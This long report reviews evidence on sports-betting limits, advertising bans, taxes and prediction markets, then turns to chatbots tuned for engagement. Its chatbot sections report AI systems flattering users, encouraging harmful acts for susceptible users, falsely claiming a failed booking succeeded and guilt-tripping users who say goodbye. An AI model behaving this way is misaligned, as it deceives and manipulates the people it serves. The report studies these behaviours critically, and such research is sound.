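Most US sportsbooks let customers set their own limits, but few customers do. Those who do may already have wanted to cut down, so any drop in their losses may not be due to the limit. To avoid this problem, a 2019 trial by Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring randomly assigned some customers of an online gambling company to receive a prompt to set a deposit limit of any size. The prompted customers were more likely to set limits, but their losses over the next 90 days were no lower than those of the unprompted group. In a study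 by Brown and colleagues, American bettors also chose limits that would have reduced their betting only slightly.

Changing the default has a clearer effect on the limits people set. Before October 2024, the vast majority of new Dutch customers chose a monthly deposit limit above €350, or €150 for young adults. Once customers had to contact the operator to set a limit that high, fewer than half did. They could still choose a high limit, so the fall came from the small extra effort and the accompanying warning. Sasaki and colleagues recommend limits that apply unless a customer opts out, with reductions taking effect immediately and increases only after a delay. They also warn that people with gambling problems often bypass voluntary limits.

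Brief messages seem to have little effect. Newall and colleagues (2023) tested the British industry's "Take Time to Think" slogan in a randomized experiment with online roulette and found no credible evidence that it reduced betting.

Phone calls can reduce heavy gamblers' losses much more than letters. Norsk Tipping randomly assigned heavy gamblers to receive a phone call, a letter or no contact, with 1,003 people in each group. The caller encouraged them to think about their gambling and helped them take action if they wanted to. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports that theoretical losses fell over the next 12 months by 30 percent in the phone group, 13 percent in the letter group and 7 percent in the no-contact group. Theoretical loss is the amount staked multiplied by the house margin, which removes the effect of luck.

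The reduction in the comparison group is expected, because people chosen during a period of heavy gambling often return to their usual level without help. Compared with that group, the phone group lost about 25 percent less:

1 − (0.70 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.25

The published graph covers only the 596 sets of three matched customers for whom the trial went as planned. If the 30 percent figure also describes only them, and the other customers behaved like the comparison group, the average effect across everyone the company tried to call would be closer to 15 percent. That is still a large effect for one phone call, and it lasted a year. Members of the phone group also lowered their loss limits more often. A private sportsbook would have less reason than a state-owned company to make the calls, since they would reduce its earnings from its best customers.

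### Which limits have the strongest evidence

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence about their effects, so a measure shown not to work can rank high. A measure near the bottom may be effective, but its effect is less certain.

| Measure | Main evidence | Effect on spending | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls to heavy gamblers | Randomized trial over a year | 15 to 25% lower | Unknown |
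| Prompts and brief messages | Randomized trials | Little or none | Unknown |
| Ban on banknotes in slot machines | Before-and-after studies, and a reverse change in Australia | Lower with the ban, higher when notes returned | Fewer problems among Norwegian adolescents |
| Dutch deposit thresholds | Records from licensed operators, without a comparison country | About 23% lower per player on licensed sites | No visible change, but the survey was small |
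| Credit card bans | Australian bank data and British surveys | Modest fall among card users | No clear improvement |
| Removal of slot machines | Repeated surveys in Norway | Fewer people gambled | Unclear |
| Limits across all operators | Customer surveys and second-hand reports | Probably lower on licensed sites | Uncertain |
| Maximum stakes | Calculation of possible losses | Actual reduction unclear | Unknown |
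| Sweden's temporary cap | Before-and-after figures during the pandemic | Unclear | Unknown |

The Dutch and Australian results are the most relevant to sports betting because both include sports bettors' behavior. The Dutch thresholds reduced heavy spending much more than the Australian card ban, which mainly put off casual customers. Even in the Netherlands, though, the average loss on accounts used only for sports or horse racing was €63 a month in late 2025, while the median was €21. With losses this uneven, a threshold low enough to protect people on small incomes would also stop many wealthier customers who can afford to lose the same amount. Checking each customer's income would separate the two groups, but bettors would have to provide financial records that unlicensed sites don't require.

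## Advertising bans, self-exclusion, taxes and prohibition

Spending limits apply only to people who already have an account. Governments can act earlier by keeping betting illegal or by restricting the advertisements and bonuses that attract customers. They can also tax bets to make them more expensive, and let people bar themselves from gambling. The evidence on these policies is uneven, and most of it is about how much people bet rather than how many are harmed.

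### Advertising bans

Spain has the best evidence on advertising. Royal Decree 958/2020 confined gambling commercials on television and radio to between 1 and 5 a.m. and banned welcome bonuses, influencer marketing and, from the end of the 2020–21 season, sports sponsorship. New online accounts fell by more than half over the next three years, according to Focus Gaming News' *Spanish gambling signups halved after marketing restrictions*.

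Some of that fall could have happened without the decree. *Impact of Spanish gambling regulations on online gambling behavior and marketing strategies* (2025) therefore projects the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward and estimates how far the actual figures fell below that projection. *Sports sponsorship, gambling bans, and regulatory compliance*, a systematic review, reports the estimated drops as 263,000 new accounts and €216 million in total bets. The behavior of existing gamblers did not change significantly.

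The model has no comparison country, so anything else that changed in Spanish gambling after 2020, including the pandemic, could affect the estimate. New accounts also don't all belong to new gamblers, because welcome bonuses give people who already bet a reason to open accounts with several companies. Banning the bonuses would therefore reduce new accounts even if nobody gambled less.

The lack of change among existing gamblers matters more for harm, because they accounted for most of the extra spending that McCarthy and colleagues found in the United States. A rule that mainly discourages newcomers would not reduce most heavy spending in the short run, though it could prevent some people from becoming heavy bettors years later.

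Operators may not have lost much from the decree. They spent €20 million less on advertising, €2.6 million less on bonuses and €5.3 million less on sponsorship. If these figures cover the same period as the fall in bets, and operators keep 5 to 10 percent of stakes, they lost €11 million to €22 million in revenue and saved almost €28 million. Some gambling advertising probably just moves customers between companies, and a ban saves every company that expense.

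Gambling operators have found ways around Italy's near-total advertising ban, in force since 2019. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, a review of marketing restrictions, describes how they created brands such as LeoVegas.news, which look like the gambling brand but do not directly promote betting, and kept them visible in professional football. Cryptocurrency and trading apps also took up sponsorships. Early analysts expected that the ban would not slow the market's growth, and later research supported this, though the market may have grown faster without the ban. *Between fiscal returns and social harm* reports that Italian politicians have since debated reopening sports sponsorship in exchange for a levy on betting revenue, and that Spain's Supreme Court has annulled parts of the Spanish decree.

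Belgium's 2023 ban covers online as well as traditional advertising, including personalized ads and streaming, according to *Towards Understanding Contemporary Gambling Advertising in Sub‐Saharan Africa*. Data on how Belgians' gambling changed in response are only beginning to appear. The Netherlands banned untargeted advertising, such as television commercials and billboards, in July 2023 and sports sponsorship two years later. Its deposit thresholds took effect in October 2024, between the two bans, so national revenue figures can't separate the effect of the advertising rules from that of the thresholds.

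Britain's gambling industry voluntarily stopped advertising during live sport before the evening watershed in 2019. *How did the ‘whistle-to-whistle’ ban affect gambling advertising on TV?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2024) compared 468 live football games from autumn 2018 with 581 from autumn 2019 and found fewer gambling advertisements around the later games. The study did not measure betting, and companies could move their advertising spending to other media.

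American states have less freedom to copy these bans because the First Amendment protects commercial speech. In The Regulatory Review's *How Should Regulators Address Sports Betting Advertisements?*, law professor Mark Conrad accepts that a complete ban would be unconstitutional and proposes restricting gambling commercials to late night, as broadcasters already do with indecent material. States mostly regulate the content of advertisements. Massachusetts fined one sportsbook $25,000 for promoting a "Can't Lose Parlay". Sasaki and colleagues report that Maine prohibits sportsbooks from advertising bonuses to the general public.

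Bans on television advertising don't cover the messages operators send to their own customers, which a trial by Rockloff and colleagues linked to more betting. A marketing company claimed in 2023 that its tools had raised the rate at which DraftKings users opened notifications by 199 percent, according to The Regulatory Review. If a television ban leads operators to spend more on notifications, it could protect newcomers while increasing pressure on existing customers.

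### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion lets people ask gambling companies to refuse their bets for a set period. If each company keeps its own list, someone who wants to gamble can open an account with another company. National registers solve part of this problem. One registration with GamStop bars a person from every licensed online gambling company in Britain, and one with BetStop bars them from every licensed online and phone bookmaker in Australia. In the United States each state makes its own rules, so excluding yourself in one state may not stop you from betting in another.

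Sasaki and colleagues report that 50 to 70 percent of participants in self-exclusion programs say they gamble less, but warn that few people enroll and some get around the ban. Those percentages have no comparison group, and people tend to enroll when their gambling is at its worst, so many would have cut back anyway.

Enrollment counts show how many people want help, but not whether the register works. Licensed operators' records can't settle this either, because they show no further bets from a customer who quits or from one who moves to an offshore site. To measure the register's effect, researchers would need bank records that include payments to unlicensed sites, and a comparison group, such as people who applied but whose exclusion began a few weeks later. Without that evidence, the size of the benefit is uncertain, though a register is inexpensive and affects only people who ask for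 it.

### Illinois's tax on every bet

Most states tax sportsbooks' revenue, and customers never see that tax. Illinois also charges sportsbooks for each bet. Since July 2025, each online sportsbook has paid 25 cents for each of its first 20 million bets in a fiscal year and 50 cents for every bet after that. It also pays a revenue tax that rises from 20 to 40 percent for larger operators and, since January 2026, a 10.25 percent tax in Chicago.

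FanDuel and DraftKings began charging customers a flat 50 cents per bet in September, WAND's *Online Sports Betting* reports. Other operators added surcharges or set minimum bets. At first, the 50-cent fee was higher than the per-bet tax FanDuel and DraftKings paid. In September, DraftKings paid $4.1 million in tax on 11.25 million bets, or about 36 cents per bet, according to InGame. FanDuel paid about 41 cents.

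The Daily Herald reports that Illinois customers placed 27.6 million fewer bets between September and December than in the same months of 2024. The total amount staked hardly changed. *Revenue Roundup* (Dorson, 2026) gives figures for March that can be used to calculate the average bet.

| Illinois, March | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | 29.0 million | 21.4 million | −26% |
| Handle | $1.40 billion | $1.39 billion | −1% |
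| Average bet | $48 | $65 | +35% |

A flat fee explains this pattern. Fifty cents adds 10 percent to the cost of a $5 bet but only 0.1 percent to the cost of a $500 bet. A customer who used to place five $10 bets can avoid $2 in fees by placing one $50 bet. Some people probably combined their bets, and others stopped making small ones.

The year-on-year comparison understates the effect on the money staked, because betting was growing elsewhere. The national handle rose by about 13 percent in 2025, from the $148 billion that Sasaki and colleagues give for 2024. If Illinois would otherwise have kept pace, its handle in March was 12 percent lower than it would have been without the tax. The response that Brown and colleagues measured, about 11 percent less betting for each extra cent per dollar staked, gives a similar prediction. Fifty cents on a $65 bet is 0.77 cents per dollar:

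0.77 × 11 ≈ 8 percent

The two figures are close enough to suggest that bettors respond to a price they can see. The 12 percent figure is less reliable, since growth in Illinois might have slowed anyway.

Rival sportsbooks picked up little of the lost volume. In January, FanDuel and DraftKings together took 7.9 million fewer bets than a year earlier (Altruda, *Illinois Sportsbooks Continue To Report Wagering Declines*, 2026). Fanatics and bet365 gained 1.9 million between them, and bet365 had not been operating in Illinois the year before. The industry says the tax is driving customers to illegal sites, according to Beecher Local's *Illinois sports wagers decline after implementation of new tax* (2025). Some may have moved to those sites, but the total amount wagered barely fell, so they can't have taken a quarter of the money with them.

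The tax had raised $83.6 million by the end of February, according to InGame. Its effect on harm is unclear because states report the number of bets but not the number of bettors. People who stake large amounts hardly notice 50 cents a bet. The fee falls most heavily on rapid in-play betting. Someone who places sixty $5 bets during a game would pay $30 in fees, as much as they lose on average on the bets. The fee might stop them, which a stake limit could not do, but if they keep betting the same way, their average loss doubles.

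The effect of the higher revenue tax is harder to detect. Operators can pass the tax on to bettors by offering worse odds, and in April Illinois sportsbooks' revenue rose even though the number of bets and the amount wagered both fell, according to Dorson's *Illinois Sportsbooks Report Increased Revenue On Fewer Bets, Lower Handle* (2026). But the share of wagers that sportsbooks kept also rose in Virginia, which has no such tax, so parlays or luck could explain the increase in Illinois.

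### What prohibition prevents

The studies of legalization also measure what prohibition prevents. States that kept their bans avoided roughly the rise in serious delinquency that legalization caused elsewhere, apart from the harm from residents crossing a border to bet. A state where betting is already legal can't use these estimates to predict the effect of a ban. People who have bet on their phones for five years have habits, and perhaps debts, that they wouldn't have had without the apps, and they may look harder for a substitute.

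Offshore sites are the traditional substitute, and nobody has a reliable count of what Americans stake there. Sasaki and colleagues cite indirect evidence from a Pew survey, in which the share of adults who said they had bet on sports in the past year rose from 19 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2025. The whole increase came from online betting, which rose from 6 to 10 percent. If legal apps had only taken customers from illegal bookmakers, the total should have stayed the same. The true rise could be smaller, because some people may have become more willing to admit to betting once it was legal.

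There is little evidence on how much betting moves from legal to illegal sites when legal betting is restricted. It comes mainly from Brown and colleagues' one-month experiment, in which illegal betting replaced little of the legal betting, and from conflicting Dutch estimates. Some betting does move to illegal sites, but there is no good evidence that this cancels out most of a restriction's effect. A legal substitute available on every phone could offset much more of it.

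### Betting through prediction markets

A customer of a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket buys a contract that pays $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses. At a price of 60 cents, the buyer risks 60 cents to win 40, as in a bet with odds that imply a 60 percent chance. A sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet, while an exchange matches the buyer with someone who thinks the team will lose and earns a fee. This distinction is not absolute, since Kalshi sometimes takes part in trades on its own platform, as the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*.

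This structure lets the companies claim that state gambling law does not apply to them. They pay no state betting tax and offer fewer consumer protections. State self-exclusion lists bind the sportsbooks that a state licenses, so a person on one of those lists may still be able to trade sports contracts. DraftKings and FanDuel have launched their own prediction markets in states without legal sports betting, according to Sasaki and colleagues, so residents of those states can now stake money on games with them.

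The legal argument depends on the meaning of "swap". The Commodity Exchange Act gives a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), authority over swaps. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defined swaps broadly enough to cover some contracts whose payment depends on an event with economic consequences. Kalshi argues that a football result is such an event, since teams, hotels and broadcasters gain or lose money from it, and that federal authority prevents states from regulating contracts on it.

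This argument seems too broad. A bet at an ordinary sportsbook depends on the same football result, so it would also be a swap, and the states would have had no authority to license sportsbooks after 2018. In October 2026 the CFTC declared that sports contracts on its exchanges are swaps but sportsbook wagers are not, as VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026) reports. New York disputes the distinction in court.

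Federal appeals courts have split:

| Appeals court | State | Decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | New Jersey | For Kalshi, 2–1 (April 6) |
| Ninth Circuit | Nevada | Against Kalshi, 3–0 (August 28) |
| Sixth Circuit | Ohio and Tennessee | Against Kalshi, 3–0 (September 25) |
| Fourth Circuit | Maryland | Against Kalshi, 2–1 (November 17) |

The Third Circuit held that sports contracts are swaps and that federal law probably overrides New Jersey's (ElHachem, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court*). The Sixth Circuit held that they are not swaps, and that federal law would not protect them from state gambling law even if they were (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). The Sixth Circuit's second holding matters because it would stand even under the CFTC's new definition.

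New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to settle the question, and Robinhood and an exchange owned by Crypto.com filed their own petitions. The Court had not agreed to hear any of them by late November, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker*, which lists 146 lawsuits in 31 states and the District of Columbia. Until the Court decides, the legality of buying a sports contract depends partly on which appeals court covers the buyer's state.

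The CFTC has sided with the exchanges. On December 4 it approved a final rule on when it may prohibit event contracts as contrary to the public interest. The rule replaces blanket bans on some kinds of contract with a two-step test, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). On December 3 the agency proposed strict rules on advertising to ordinary customers, so prediction markets may end up with national advertising rules that sportsbooks don't have.

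Researchers have little evidence yet on whether prediction markets add to total betting or take customers from sportsbooks. Prediction markets opened nationwide, which left no states without them for comparison, but court rulings are starting to create some. A federal judge ruled in August that Utah could enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi, prosecutors charged the company and its two founders in October, and on November 23 Kalshi stopped letting customers in Utah open new contracts. The same day, a judge in New Mexico ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts on the lands of four tribes. If other states force prediction markets out at different dates, economists could use bank records to see whether people there save more, return to offshore sites or drive to a neighboring state.

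## How chatbots come to be tuned for engagement

A sportsbook can change its odds, its offers and the layout of its app, but it doesn't control the games. A chatbot's developer has more control, because the program writes every reply and the company can record what the user does next. Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, has chosen replies directly for how well they keep people talking. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on its users' approval, and the chatbot ended up flattering them.

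### Choosing replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai tuned its chatbot for engagement. The chatbot is now obsolete, but the paper explains every step by which users' behavior shapes the replies they receive. The company started with a small open language model and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made the model bland.

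Chai then needed to know which replies were engaging. Paying people to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so it labeled replies based on what users did. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button that generates a different one.

Chai used millions of these labeled replies to train a reward model, a second and much smaller program that estimates how likely a reply is to earn a good label. When a user sends a message, the chatbot drafts four replies, and the app shows only the one that the reward model scores highest.

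Suppose someone tells a chatbot late at night that they have argued with their sister and are tired, and the score is the chance that they will send another message.

| Candidate reply | Chance of another message |
|---|---|
| Advice to sleep and call her tomorrow | 0.86 |
| A few words of sympathy | 0.90 |
| A suggestion to apologize | 0.90 |
| A question about what she said that hurt most | 0.94 |

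Without the reward model, the app would show one of the four at random, and the chance of another message would average 0.90. With it, the app shows the question. If every turn offered a similar choice, the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation would be:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 10 without the reward model
1 ÷ (1 − 0.94) ≈ 17 with the reward model

Raising the chance that a user sends another message from 90% to 94% makes the average conversation two-thirds longer, because the gain applies after every reply. Advice to go to sleep scores lowest on this measure, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

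Chai's main metric was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. It randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model, and ran its 30-day tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30 percent. The largest gain in length in the detailed results is 54 percent, and part of that came from switching to a better underlying chatbot. Each tenfold increase in the number of labeled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, so an app with more users can tune its replies more effectively.

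One 30-day test compared reward models trained on different labels:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 percent increase raises that number to 13.

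Selecting for longer conversations worked, but it brought back fewer people than avoiding replies that users rejected. A company that wants customers to return therefore has some reason to care about what they dislike, while a company that only wants longer sessions does not. Neither measure shows whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, but the gambling research on wanting and liking gives some reason to doubt that. Chai kept the assumption in a follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used retention and time spent to judge the quality of its chatbots.

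### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to favor replies that score highly on several reward signals. Unlike Chai's filter, this process changes the chatbot itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company also decides how much weight to give each signal.

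In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. An invented case shows what such a signal can do. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the original signals and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the original signals alone, the honest reply wins. If approval gets a share *w* of the total weight, the scores are:

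honest reply: 0.8 − 0.3*w*
flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher when *w* is more than one-third. This can happen even if neither signal is faulty, since a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation. It believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Besides the new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the changes involved the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

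OpenAI had some warning. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, although its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the company's checks before release tested for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favorable user data over the testers' impressions.

The new version reached all users on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

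### What usage figures decided

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important yardstick. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate updates on some of its users. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

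According to both accounts, user tests outweighed the testers' doubts. The newspaper, citing unnamed staff, adds that return visits were part of the case for HH. OpenAI does list "usage patterns" as something it examines in such tests. If the employees are right, the update fits the definition of an engagement-optimized product, because the company chose between versions partly by how often people came back.

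Returning to the previous version did not remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and cut off access to GPT-4o. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called it the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. The protest shows that a flattering chatbot can be hard to withdraw once people are attached to it.

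The newspaper also describes a safeguard that OpenAI was slow to adopt. After an early study of heavy users, the company's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the company did not pursue the idea for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is surely true for many people, but problem gamblers also come back every day, so a high return rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a useful product from a compulsive habit.

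### Training on feedback from susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which training on user approval led to behavior much worse than flattery. The researchers started with a small open model that its maker had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model, and trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then repeated the process with new conversations.

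In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model told them about it, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

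Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only 2 percent of the simulated users in the therapy setting susceptible. The others preferred good advice. The model learned to recognize the susceptible users from their descriptions and encouraged drug use only with them.

A small calculation shows why training pushes in this direction. Suppose good advice earns a thumbs-up from 70 percent of all users. Harmful encouragement earns one from 90 percent of susceptible users and 10 percent of everyone else. The average approval is then:

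| Who gets harmful encouragement | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.0% |
| Everybody | 11.6% |
| Only the susceptible 2 percent | 70.4% |

Training raises approval most by treating the two groups differently. The overall gain is only 0.4 percentage points, so a company comparing average ratings before and after training would see almost no change.

Williams and colleagues found that public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either, since scores barely changed. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making the trip.

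The main limitation is that the researchers built susceptibility into their simulated users, so the experiments show what this kind of training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Running the same test on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, probably unethical. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behavior, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

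### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Sportsbooks use notifications and bonuses to bring back customers who have left, but a chatbot can respond while the user is still trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how often six popular apps responded manipulatively to a goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but no human users took part. Two of the researchers judged whether each response was manipulative.

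| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average is 37.4 percent excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and about 31 percent including it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that the companion would suffer and role-playing an attempt to hold the user back by force.

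The table doesn't show that companies trained their chatbots to do this. Chai, which had published a method for lengthening conversations, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, though it may have changed its method by then. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a language model playing a jealous lover might beg someone to stay because characters in fiction do. A company can still profit from a response it didn't plan, and can keep it if it does well in the company's tests.

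De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly chosen responses, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a polite farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages, which was close to zero after the polite farewell, while time spent rose about sixfold.

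Any response that invites an answer would probably produce part of that increase, since a polite farewell leaves nothing to reply to. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many wrote back only to be polite.

These tactics can also hurt the company. In another experiment, people who saw manipulative farewells were more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticize it to others, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. As in Chai's tests, tactics that prolong a conversation may not bring people back. But the participants had no history with the companion, and someone who has talked to it every night for a year might react quite differently. The tactics also depend on users saying goodbye, which happened in only 12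 to 23 percent of conversations in the three data sets the researchers examined, although the share was higher in long conversations.

### What companies say about time, advertising and subscriptions

How a company earns money affects which kind of engagement it has reason to pursue. A subscriber pays the same fee for one message or a thousand, and each message uses the company's computing power. The company needs subscribers to return often enough that they renew, but it gains nothing from longer conversations. If the company sells ads, each additional answer gives it another place to show one.

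OpenAI has started running ads in ChatGPT while promising not to optimize it for the time people spend there. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do. In January 2026, it went further in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised that ads would not influence answers, and limited them to the free version and Go, an $8-a-month subscription. In March, OpenAI (2026) reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures don't show whether people were talking to ChatGPT for longer.

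ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, when the service had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion in early December, after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Even the higher figure is less than $3 a year per weekly user, while a Go subscriber pays $96. For now, OpenAI gains far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing them more ads, but the gap will narrow if advertising keeps growing.

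OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would carry no ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the replies would give the company an incentive to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it has no incentive to sell users' attention, but it still benefits when subscribers keep coming back. The announcement sets a policy on advertising but doesn't describe how Anthropic chooses between versions of Claude.

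Anthropic treats return rates as an engagement metric that may conflict with being helpful, since the most useful conversation may need no follow-up. OpenAI, by contrast, tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

There is little public evidence of how either company applies its policy. The best comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competition. He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told users that it didn't measure success by time spent. The goal does not break that promise, because it is for the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, not how long they use it.

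## What trials show about chatbots' effects on users

De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot can keep people talking for an extra minute by hinting that it has one more thing to say, but a longer conversation is not in itself a harm. To learn whether chatbots leave people better or worse off, researchers have to follow the same users for weeks or months. Several teams have done this, and unlike most researchers who study betting, they can randomly assign people to different versions of the product. In most of these trials, the average effect on loneliness and mental health is close to zero. The signs of harm come mainly from heavy users, the group on which trials are worst at measuring effects.

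### A chatbot at five levels of warmth

The most detailed trials come from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers wanted to vary how hard a chatbot tries to befriend its users while changing as little else as possible. Written instructions to be friendly don't do this reliably, because a user can ask the chatbot to behave differently. The researchers instead used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it wrote. They found the numbers by training on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendlier and one more distant. Adding the vector makes the model express emotions and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it makes the model formal and impersonal.

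The researchers set the vector to five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, for £12 an hour. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a survey a month later.

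The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Scores on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trials used. The results therefore can't separate the effects of a chatbot's friendliness from those of its flattery.

### Less liking, more attachment

Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100. The table compares the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

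| Rating | Warm minus cold, on average | Change in the gap over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 | No clear change |
| The chatbot understands me | +10.3 | Narrowed |
| I feel sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Widened by almost a point a week |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |

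People found the warm chatbots more engaging at first, but slowly tired of them and grew to like the cold ones more. The warm versions were never more helpful. Much chatbot training chooses between replies based on single conversations, which would lead developers to overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same trait and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model had a strength equivalent to about 0.3, close to the peak.

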